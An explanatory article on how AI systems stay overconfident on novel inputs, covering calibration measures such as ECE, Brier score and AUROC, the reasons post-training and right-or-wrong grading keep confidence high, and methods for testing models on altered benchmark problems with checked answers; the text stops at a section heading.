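# Overconfidence of AI systems on novel inputs: how often they are wrong, and how to find out by adversarial testing

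## What it means to be overconfident on a novel input

An AI system is overconfident when the probability it assigns to its answers is higher than the share of those answers that are right. Overconfidence does the most harm on novel inputs, which differ from the system's training data. A system that does well on average can make far more mistakes on these inputs, and if its confidence does not fall too, users and programs that act on its answers get no warning. Researchers look for overconfidence by comparing accuracy and confidence on ordinary and unusual inputs. They also use adversarial testing, deliberately looking for inputs or challenges that make a system fail instead of sampling typical ones.

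### A case from medical imaging

In about one person in 500, the two kidneys are joined at their lower ends, a variant called a horseshoe kidney. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 100 medical images of unusual anatomy like this and 100 matched images of typical anatomy. The questions were basic, such as how many kidneys or fingers the patient had. Average accuracy fell from 71% on typical anatomy to 28% on unusual anatomy. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score on the typical images, 89.9%, but got 25.0% of the unusual ones right. When a patient had a single fused kidney, the models answered that there were two in 96% of cases. Three medical students who took the same test scored 91.2% on the typical images and 83.0% on the unusual ones, so the unusual images were somewhat harder but still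 readable.

To check confidence, the researchers also offered "Unsure" as an answer. Frontier models chose it for 3.1% of the typical images and 2.5% of the unusual ones. This check is crude, because a model that never picks "Unsure" might still report a lower probability when asked. But a hospital that relied on that option as a safeguard would have received a warning for about one in forty unusual images.

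Those models date from 2025, but newer models show a similar drop in accuracy. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) paired generated pictures of common things with edited copies, such as a rabbit with four ears, and asked 16 models to count the parts. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the original pictures to 49.5% on the edited ones. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%, while people scored near 98% on both sets. The main runs had step-by-step reasoning switched off, but switching it on in four of the models raised accuracy on the edited pictures by only 3.8 points. The study did not measure confidence, so it shows how often the models were wrong on the edited pictures but not whether they were overconfident.

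### Familiar and novel inputs

A novel, or out-of-distribution, input is unlike those in a system's training data. A familiar, or in-distribution, input is of a kind well represented in that data. Whether an input is novel or familiar depends on the system. An image of a horseshoe kidney may be novel to a model trained mostly on internet images but familiar to a classifier trained on a kidney clinic's archive.

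Novelty also comes in degrees, which researchers can measure when the training data are public. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) does this for the language model OLMo 2 by counting how often each run of six tokens (words or pieces of words) in a statement occurs in the training text, averaging the counts and taking the logarithm. A lower score means a more novel statement. In an experiment from *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), researchers control novelty by training a small model from scratch on simple stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then giving it text with typos in a chosen share of the words. Practically every typo is new to that model.

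Outsiders can rarely do either for a commercial system. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers out of 100 for what they disclose, reported an average of 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. In most studies, researchers therefore have to infer novelty from something they can observe, such as the rarity of a condition, the amount of text in a language, or an edit that few people are likely to have made before.

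A problem can also be unfamiliar even when its wording is common. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user wanted to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. With no further instructions, the model got it wrong in all 20 trials. Every phrase in the question is ordinary, but the question is unusual because the short distance has no bearing on the answer.

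A system's failure on an input does not prove that the input was novel, because the system may know the relevant fact and fail to use it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 trap questions with distracting details. Models that fell for a trap could often supply the missing fact once those details were removed. If testers label inputs as novel because a system failed on them, then systems fail more on novel inputs by definition. Testers have to assign the label first, based on something other than the system's answers.

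### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Confidence is the probability a system gives that its answer is right. A system may express it in words, as a probability for each option, or in some other way, and the definitions are the same in every case. For a set of *n* answers, $c_i$ is the confidence in answer *i*, and $y_i$ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points:

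$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i$$

Current models can be either overconfident or underconfident. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that on a task of attributing written answers to authors by age, Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with a mean confidence of 67%, so it was underconfident by 27 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident by about 10 points on the same task.

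Calibration is a stricter requirement: confidence has to agree with accuracy at every level, so that of the answers given at 80% confidence, 80% are right. In symbols, $\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$ for every value *p* that the system reports. A gap of zero does not guarantee this, because overconfidence at one level can cancel underconfidence at another. Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents that cancellation. It sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the absolute distance between mean confidence and accuracy in each group *b*, and weights it by the group's size $n_b$:

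$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

The result depends on the choice of group boundaries. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that this choice can change which of two methods ranks higher.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

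A Brier score of zero is perfect, and a system that reports 50% confidence in every answer scores 0.25. A wrong answer scores 0.36 at 60% confidence and 0.98 at 99%.

Recalibration means adjusting confidence figures after the fact, using answers that someone has checked for correctness. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities (Dogah, 2026, *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*). Dogah's experiments deal with cases where people disagree about the right answer, which a single label of 0 or 1 simplifies. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, temperature scaling fitted to single labels had a worse Brier score against the spread of human judgments than scaling fitted directly to those judgments.

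Discrimination is a different property. It concerns whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, and the usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve):

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_i > c_j \mid y_i = 1,\ y_j = 0)$$

with ties counting half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence; AUROC is how often the bet wins. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering. Because only the order counts, a system that inflates all its confidence figures by the same amount keeps the same AUROC, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes.

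A system can have either property without the other. Suppose a system is right 85% of the time and attaches 85% to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated: its gap and its ECE are both zero. Its AUROC is 0.5, and nobody could use its confidence to decide which answers to check. Now suppose another system gives 99% to each right answer and 98% to each wrong one. It has an AUROC of 1, and if half its answers are wrong it is also overconfident by almost 50 points. The Brier score responds to both properties. Lin and colleagues cite a 1973 result by Allan Murphy that splits it into parts:

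$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$$

Reliability here is the squared miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far accuracy varies between confidence levels, and $\bar{y}$ is overall accuracy. For the system that always reports 85%, reliability and resolution are both zero.

Some deployed models lack both properties. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audited Apple's on-device language model, which has about three billion parameters and is available to app developers. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100, with an ECE of 70 points and an AUROC of 0.47. About 68% of its answers were confident errors (called "unknown unknowns" in older papers), meaning wrong answers given with high confidence, here at least 80 out of 100. Recalibration could lower the average stated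 confidence to match the model's accuracy, which was below a third, but a uniform correction would not help anyone find the right answers. The audit covers only stated confidence because Apple's interface does not expose the model's internal probabilities.

### What an average hides

All of these measures describe a system on a particular set of inputs, and the choice of set can determine the result. For example, a hypothetical system might report 90% confidence on familiar inputs and be right 88% of the time, but report 85% confidence on novel inputs and be right only 55% of the time. One in ten of its inputs is novel.

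| | Familiar inputs | Novel inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Mean confidence | 90% | 85% | 89.5% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 55% | 84.7% |
| Error rate | 12% | 45% | 15.3% |
| Overconfidence gap | 2 points | 30 points | 4.8 points |

The pooled error rate is 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 45 = 15.3%, and the pooled gap is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8 points. Novel inputs make up a tenth of the system's use but account for 29% of its errors (4.5 of the 15.3 points). Its accuracy is 33 points lower on novel inputs than on other inputs, while its confidence is only 5 points lower. Someone who saw only the last column would miss this and think the system was decent and slightly too confident.

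The other metrics do not fix the problem with the average. If every familiar answer has exactly 90% confidence and every novel answer exactly 85%, the pooled ECE is also 4.8 points. AUROC is 0.61, which is above chance only because confidence differs slightly between the two groups. Within either group, confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose the same system instead reports 84.7%, its overall accuracy, as its confidence on every input. Its pooled gap and ECE fall to zero, and its Brier score barely moves, from 0.129 to 0.130, but it is still overconfident by 29.7 points on novel inputs. A claim that a system is calibrated therefore means little unless it specifies the inputs. Pooled figures also depend on the mix of inputs. If novel inputs grow from 10% to 30% of use, the original system's pooled error rate rises to 21.9% and its pooled gap to 10.4 points,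 even though the system has not changed.

The usual remedy is to measure a slice, a subset of inputs that share a property, separately from the whole. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) did this by language, testing 25 decision models on the same items in English and 13 other languages. Decision models are language models tuned to output a probability for each option so that software can act on it directly. In English, their mean confidence exceeded their accuracy by only 0.4 points. In the other languages, accuracy was on average 3.5 points lower than in English, and confidence was 1.8 points lower. In Tamil, the drops were 7.8 and 5.0 points.

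These gaps are small compared with the invented 30 points, and a language with less training text is only a stand-in for novelty, but the gaps matter in practice. If a program accepts answers above a confidence threshold set so that 5% of accepted answers are wrong in English, 10% of the answers it accepts in Tamil are wrong. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil, with an AUROC of 0.853 compared with 0.895 in English. Results were worse in narrower categories, with the gap growing by 11.6 points on safety questions in Swahili.

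A model can be underconfident on average and still be overconfident on the inputs that matter. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, tested a medical language model on controlled diagnostic choices. It was right 93.5% of the time at a mean confidence of 78.4%, so overall it was underconfident by 15 points. Its AUROC of 0.876 is good evidence that confidence scores can be informative. But its errors clustered in one group of cases with conflicting evidence, where it was overconfident. Lin and colleagues found something similar for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Pooling all stages of a task hid overconfidence that appeared only in the late stages.

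For any system in use, we therefore need to find out how much higher its error rate is on novel inputs than on familiar ones, and whether its confidence falls enough to reflect the difference. A system can make more errors on novel inputs without becoming more overconfident. On the reasoning tasks in the study by Du and colleagues, for example, the models' accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points outside English.

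## Why confidence stays high on novel inputs

Nothing in ordinary training specifically lowers a system's confidence on novel inputs. Training corrects the system's outputs on the training data, and its outputs on other inputs depend on the network's structure and on what training rewarded. Either can keep confidence high while accuracy falls. Knowing these causes helps a tester choose which inputs to try.

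### Image classifiers far from their training data

The clearest explanation for high confidence on novel inputs comes from research on image classifiers. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, approach complete certainty as an input grows in magnitude. These networks consist of units that replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged.

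1. For any given input, some units output zero and the rest pass their values on. While that pattern stays the same, the whole network is a linear function, $f(x) = Vx + a$, which gives one score per class. The number of patterns is finite, so they divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions. Each region is convex, which means that a straight line that leaves it never comes back.
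2. Multiply an input *x* by a growing number α. The result moves outward along a straight line. The line cannot return to a region it has left, and it will eventually run out of new ones, so from some point on it stays in a single region.
3. In that region, class *k* has the score $\alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ is its row of *V*. The constants $a_k$ stay fixed while the first term grows in proportion to α, so the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls steadily ahead of the others.
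4. Softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, depends only on these leads. If $\Delta_l$ is the lead of the top class over class *l*, the top class gets the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l} e^{-\Delta_l}}$$

and as the leads grow, *p* tends to 1.

Suppose a classifier's scores in the final region are 0.5α + 1 for "cat" and 0.3α + 2 for "dog". At α = 1, it gives "dog" 69%. It gives "cat" 99.3% at α = 30 and 99.99% at α = 50, although only the scale of the pixel values has changed. The result holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical rows in *V*. Temperature scaling does not help, because dividing every score by the same number makes confidence rise more slowly but still approach 100%.

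The theorem does not strictly cover images, because pixel values have a maximum. To check how much protection that limit gives, Hein and colleagues took a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships. They multiplied the pixel values in images of random noise until the classifier's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 8.1. They then forced the pixels back into the valid range, and the classifier still gave more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of the resulting images.

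The classifier was also overconfident on ordinary pictures that fit none of its classes. On its own test photographs, its mean confidence was 94.9% and its accuracy was 91.1%, a gap of about 4 points. On photographs of house numbers, its mean confidence was 80.0% and every answer was wrong, a gap of 80 points. On random noise, its mean confidence was 82.5%, and it rose to 100.0% when the researchers searched for small changes to the noise that would increase it.

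Confidence did fall on the house numbers, though, which fits a less pessimistic result. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that a network's predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data. That constant is often close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. The two findings are compatible, because this drift is a tendency in typical data, whereas the ReLU theorem describes a limit. But with ten equally common classes, the best guess without seeing the input is 10% for each, and confidence on the house numbers was still far higher, at 80%.

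The ReLU argument does not carry over directly to language models. Their inputs are tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which can't be scaled up without limit, and they use layer normalisation or a similar step to rescale their internal values. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proved that in infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, one layer normalisation step keeps the expected output bounded, however far an input is from the training data. In the paper's small experiments with networks of ordinary size, outputs also levelled off. Bounded scores can still produce high confidence. With two options, for example, a score lead of 5 gives 99.3% confidence. But high confidence on novel inputs no longer follows from the architecture alone, and most of the evidence on language models concerns what their training rewards.

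### Pretraining calibrates familiar inputs

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and the result is called a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations, human preferences between answers, or rewards for correct answers.

Base models are often well calibrated, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose a model puts 70% on its preferred answer to a group of yes-or-no questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence to 60% would cut its average penalty from 0.696 to 0.673 without changing its answers. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated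 exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its penalty. They then assume, with partial theoretical support, that pretraining finds any adjustment that is easy for the model to learn.

To test the idea, they sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, and size made little difference.

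The explanation applies only to inputs like those in the training data. Novel inputs do not occur in training, so lowering confidence on them does not reduce the training penalty. A base model might still be calibrated on them, but the explanation gives no reason to expect it.

A calibrated base model can still be inaccurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model cannot predict from patterns in its data. It shows that a calibrated base model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. However, a calibrated model would spread its probability over many dates in these cases, and a user who saw that spread would know not to trust any single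 date.

### Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Users rarely see the spread of possible answers, only a single one. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models favours answering over admitting ignorance. Most tests award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing, so abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined used this kind of grading.

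A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, then an answer with probability *p* of being right has the expected score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. Answering pays only above the threshold *t*.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of a 20% guess | Average score of an 80% answer |
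|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in the instructions of existing benchmarks, so that a model can be expected to abstain when its confidence is below that threshold. For the 75% threshold, the paper prints a penalty of 2 for a wrong answer, but its formula gives 3.

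This incentive does the most damage on novel inputs, where a model most often has only a weak guess. It explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but it does not by itself explain why the model would report 95% confidence in the guess when asked. A student who guesses on every exam question can still know which answers were guesses. To explain the high confidence figures, we need evidence about how post-training affects the model's probabilities.

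### What post-training does to calibration

That evidence mostly points towards overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's own charts for GPT-4, which show that it was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. In experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. The most informative comparison is between three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and a version trained further on example conversations were better calibrated than a third version, which was also trained on preferences between pairs of answers and was significantly miscalibrated. Pretraining and training on example conversations use the same logarithmic penalty, which rewards accurate probabilities, but preference training does not use it.

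Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the model's mean confidence, calculated from the probabilities of its tokens, rose from about 88% to more than 98% during training. Its accuracy rose by less, and its overconfidence grew from 31.2 to 36.2 points, measured with a version of ECE that counts only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy. After training, confidence also barely varied between answers, so it was less useful for deciding which ones to check.

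The paper's explanation starts from the reward. The reward depends only on how much probability the model gives to right answers, so it doesn't favour keeping some probability on the alternatives. A perfectly trained model therefore gives wrong answers no probability on its training problems. The paper claims that such a model puts all its probability on a single chain of reasoning, but a mixture of several correct chains would earn the same reward.

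A model's scores change smoothly as its input changes, so it will still put almost all its probability on one answer when a problem closely resembles one from training. But altering one condition in a problem can make the old answer wrong. Ma and colleagues only sketch this argument, and their experiment did not test slightly altered problems. If the argument is right, testers should find that small edits to problems of a kind the model has practised produce confident errors.

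The chat format may also help keep confidence high. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested post-trained models only in that format, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the training from those of the format. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it.

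Post-training does not always cause overconfidence. Claude Fable 5, a heavily post-trained model, was underconfident by 27 points on the author-age task described earlier. When the post-trained models studied by Nakkiran and colleagues reasoned step by step before answering, they were underconfident on school arithmetic problems but overconfident on harder, competition-style ones. Testing only the easier problems would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about the harder ones.

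### A familiar name can suppress "I can't answer"

Post-training also teaches models to decline some questions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) partly traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They broke its internal activity down into features, patterns that tend to correspond to a recognisable concept. One group of features promotes replies like "I can't answer that" and appears to be active by default whenever a user asks a question. Other features, which respond to familiar people and topics, suppress this group.

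When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball" because the familiar-name features suppress the default. If the question is about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, the default stays active and the model responds that it has no record of him. To test this explanation, the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features during the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport.

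The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. Some of the familiar-name features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer for him too. In this case, recognising the person seems to have been enough to trigger an answer, whether or not the model could recall a paper.

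This finding comes from a few prompts in one small model from 2024. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and some of their interventions did not work as expected. For example, activating the unknown-name features did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. The interventions that did work often had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity, which suggests that other mechanisms are involved.

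Still, the finding suggests that testers might find more confident errors by asking obscure questions about famous people, places and works, since obscure questions about obscure people may get a refusal. Such questions are novel because the training data may contain little about the requested fact, even though the name appears in it thousands of times.

### Confidence can follow consistency instead of accuracy

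If ordinary training does not teach a model to recognise its errors, perhaps developers could train it to do so directly. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what models learn from such training. They trained each of ten fairly small open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely it was to get it right. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. They kept whole topics out of training to use for testing, so a model trained on pharmacology and surgery might be tested on ophthalmology.

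The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy rose from only 0.04 before training to 0.73 on the test topics after training. Part of that rise may come from a change in how the researchers measured confidence. They asked the models for a percentage before training, but afterwards they used a probe, a small add-on that calculates a number from the model's internal activity.

The more important finding is about what the trained confidence measures. The researchers compared two quantities. Accuracy on a question was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Output consistency was how far the model concentrated its probability on any one option, right or wrong:

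$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Here *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them. Entropy is highest when all the options are equally probable, which makes consistency 0. Consistency is 1 when one option gets all the probability. Suppose a model gives 97% to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others, including the right one. Its accuracy on the question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

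On the medical questions, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was about right on questions that it reliably answered correctly, but it was also high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. It never fell below 25%, the score from random guessing, although the model did worse than that on many questions. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

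Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The arithmetic test consisted of easy multiplications, which are very similar to the easy additions and harder multiplications in the training set. When they gave the arithmetic-trained models academic or medical questions, confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy too.

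They also measured distance for individual questions. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, gave each question *q* a vector $e_q$. The distance of a test question from the training set was its average cosine distance to the 100 nearest training questions:

$$d(q) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{q'}\left(1 - \frac{e_q \cdot e_{q'}}{\|e_q\|\,\|e_{q'}\|}\right)$$

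The model's confidence was nearer to its accuracy on questions close to the training set, and nearer to its consistency on more distant ones. The correlation between distance and this shift was 0.49 over 38,581 test questions, so distance explains about a quarter of the variation.

The order of learning fits this account, because confidence began to follow consistency early in training. On the academic and medical questions, it came to follow accuracy only later, and only on the training questions. A model can calculate something like consistency for any question, but it has to learn its accuracy on each topic from examples. Yax and colleagues add that training text contains false statements, so a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. If so, its internal activity may not show that the answer is wrong.

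Several limits affect how far the study generalises. "Training data" here means the questions used to train confidence, and nobody measured how far the test questions were from the models' pretraining text. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning, and larger models might behave differently. Moving the probe from the end of the network to the middle also reduced the correlation between confidence and distance to 0.07, because confidence then followed consistency on most questions, whether they were near the training data or far from it. This result weakens the claim about distance but strengthens the warning about consistent errors.

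Asking a system the same question several times can expose an unstable guess, but not an error it makes consistently. When Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Repetition would not have exposed the error on Jo's car-wash question, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 got wrong in all 20 trials. To find consistent errors, testers need questions with independently checked answers, and should pay most attention to those where the system gives the same wrong answer nearly every time.

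## Comparing error rates on familiar problems and novel variants

Testers can measure how much more often a system errs on novel inputs by altering problems that were probably in its training data and comparing its error rates on the original problems and the novel variants. Each variant is changed so that a memorized solution no longer suffices, and its correct answer is checked. The comparison is simple to run, but its results are easy to misread because a variant may also be harder than the original.

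### The procedure

1. Choose familiar problems. Good candidates appeared online well before the model's training data ended, and many sites have copied them. Choose a second set that has circulated much less, to serve as a control.
2. Pick one kind of change, such as new numbers or an added passage, and apply it to every problem in both sets. Mixing several kinds makes the result hard to explain.
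3. Work out each variant's answer without the system under test. Have someone who has not seen that answer solve the variant as well.
4. Check that the variants are about as hard as the originals. People can attempt both versions, or the control set can show how much difficulty the change adds.
5. Run the system several times on every original and every variant, with the same settings. Count refusals and cut-off answers separately from wrong answers.
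6. Subtract each original's error rate from its variant's error rate, and average the differences.

With *J* pairs, an error rate of $e_j$ on original *j* and $e'_j$ on its variant, the estimate and its standard error are

$$D = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(e'_j - e_j), \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{J}}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the *J* differences. Working in pairs removes variation that has nothing to do with novelty, because a difficult topic raises both error rates. The number of problems usually limits precision more than the number of runs. If *s* is 30 points, 30 pairs leave a 95% margin of about ±11 points, and 120 pairs leave about ±5. Extra runs shrink only the part of *s* that comes from chance in the model's answers.

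### Making variants with checked answers

Writing variants of competition problems by hand is slow and expensive. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model turn each problem into a small program with three parts. A template holds the wording, with blanks for names and numbers. A generator picks values for the blanks, and an answer program calculates the answer. If the original says that Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob, the generator might pick 83 and 46, and the answer program would subtract 46 from 83. The answer program had to return the original answer when given the original numbers.

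This cost about $11 for each AIME competition problem, after which new variants were almost free. Experts solved 220 of the resulting problems without seeing the code and accepted every one. Eleven of these only restated the original, because the language model had failed to write a working program in 20 attempts. The experts found no errors in the other 209, which were real variants. If a share *p* of all such variants had errors, the chance of finding none in 209 would be $(1-p)^{209}$, which falls to 5% when *p* is 1.4%. The true share is therefore probably below 1.4%.

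This check matters because a model's answer can differ from the answer key when either one is wrong. When Cheng and colleagues asked for variants that required a different calculation, there was no original answer to compare with. The experts initially rejected about a quarter of these variants, but accepted 95.1% after repairs. Without the audit, a tester might have counted many of the flawed problems as model errors.

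### Separating novelty from difficulty

The variants with a different calculation also show how badly difficulty can distort the comparison. On 14 problems from one of the 2024 AIME papers, the average accuracy of 16 models fell from 84.9% on the originals to 68.7% on the variants. On AMO-Bench, a set of olympiad problems, it rose from 31.8% to 44.6%. All the variants were new to the models, so if novelty explained the whole change, it would have to have lowered accuracy by 16 points on one set and raised it by 13 on the other.

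Regression to the mean is a more likely explanation. The AMO-Bench problems had been selected because strong models found them hard, so rewritten versions tended to be easier. The AIME problems had become easy for the models, so there was more room for rewritten versions to be harder.

To isolate familiarity, Cheng and colleagues kept the calculation the same and changed only the values and wording. They did this for four sets of problems that differ in difficulty and circulation. Converted to error rates, the averages over the 16 models were:

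| Problems | Difficulty and circulation | Errors on originals | Errors on variants | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Easy, very widely circulated | 5.15% | 4.80% | −0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME | Hard, much less circulated | 41.66% | 42.70% | +1.04 |
| AIME 2025 | Hard, widely circulated | 20.79% | 27.87% | +7.08 |
| AIME 2024 | Hard, widely circulated for longer | 15.54% | 29.75% | +14.21 |

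The error rate on AIME 2024 nearly doubled, and every model did worse. Beyond-AIME is the control, because its problems are at least as hard and went through the same process. Subtracting the change in its error rate leaves an increase of about 13.2 percentage points for AIME 2024, with a 95% interval of 9.9 to 16.4.

The control does not fully rule out the possibility that the variants are harder, because it consists of different problems. Competition writers often choose numbers that allow a neat solution, and new numbers can make that solution unusable. Cheng and colleagues describe a model that applied reasoning for a square grid to a variant where it no longer worked. The model may have been following a remembered solution, but the variant may also have been harder.

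Comparing the two AIME years makes difficulty a less convincing explanation. The researchers altered both years' problems by similar amounts, yet accuracy fell twice as much on the older ones. GPT-5 had written the variants and was also one of the models tested, so the researchers repeated the work with variants written by two other models. Accuracy then fell by 12.8 and 15.1 points on AIME 2024, and by 6.9 and 6.3 points on AIME 2025. Since there are only 30 problems from 2024, they could still be unusually sensitive to new numbers. The published interval does not account for this, because it reflects variation between models, not between problems.

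Cheng and colleagues suggest a stronger test that adds problems published after every model's training data ended. If familiarity explains the result, changing the numbers in those problems should not affect scores. Even without that test, the existing results are good evidence that familiarity inflated the AIME scores of models from the generation of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. It also distorted comparisons between these models. GLM-4.6 tied for fourth place on the AIME 2024 originals but ranked twelfth on the variants.

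### New numbers, names and scenarios

Mirzadeh and colleagues popularized the method of resampling names and numbers with GSM-Symbolic (2024). They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and tested models on many versions of each. They also added clauses to the problems. According to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026), a single clause that only seemed relevant reduced accuracy by up to 65%.

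More recent models lose much less accuracy when only names and numbers change. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 model configurations, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Compared with the original GSM8K problems, average accuracy fell by 1.2 points after rewording and by 2.4 points on GSM-Symbolic, which changes names and numbers. It fell by 4.0 points when the scenario changed but the numbers and answer stayed the same, for example when a spreading disease became a spreading rumour. Accuracy fell by 8.3 points when problems combined a new scenario with GSM-Symbolic's changes, and by 13.5 points when they combined one with the changes in GSM-Plus, a benchmark that also adds distracting sentences and alters the arithmetic.

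These figures probably overstate the effect of novelty. The researchers ran three other models on each variant and discarded many of those on which all three agreed, because such variants might be too easy. The average drop of about 28% highlighted in the paper's abstract comes from the strictest setting, which discarded all of them. Versions with the same answer can also differ in difficulty. In one version of a problem, a shopper with $1,100 has $11 left. In another, 1% of the money is left, which takes an extra step to work out, and the wording leaves it unclear whether $1,100 is what the shopper had or spent.

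This may explain why Singh and colleagues found losses on GSM8K while Cheng and colleagues found none. The VeRA variants kept the original calculations and were not filtered for difficulty, and the new wording may even have removed some flaws in the original questions.

Wrong answers can help show whether a model failed on a variant because it relied on memory or because the variant was harder. When Singh and colleagues checked their variants, they found some in which the numbers had been changed by mistake. Models sometimes still gave the original problem's answer to these. An extra calculation step would not produce that error, so testers should record how often a wrong answer to a variant is the right answer to the original.

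### An irrelevant passage

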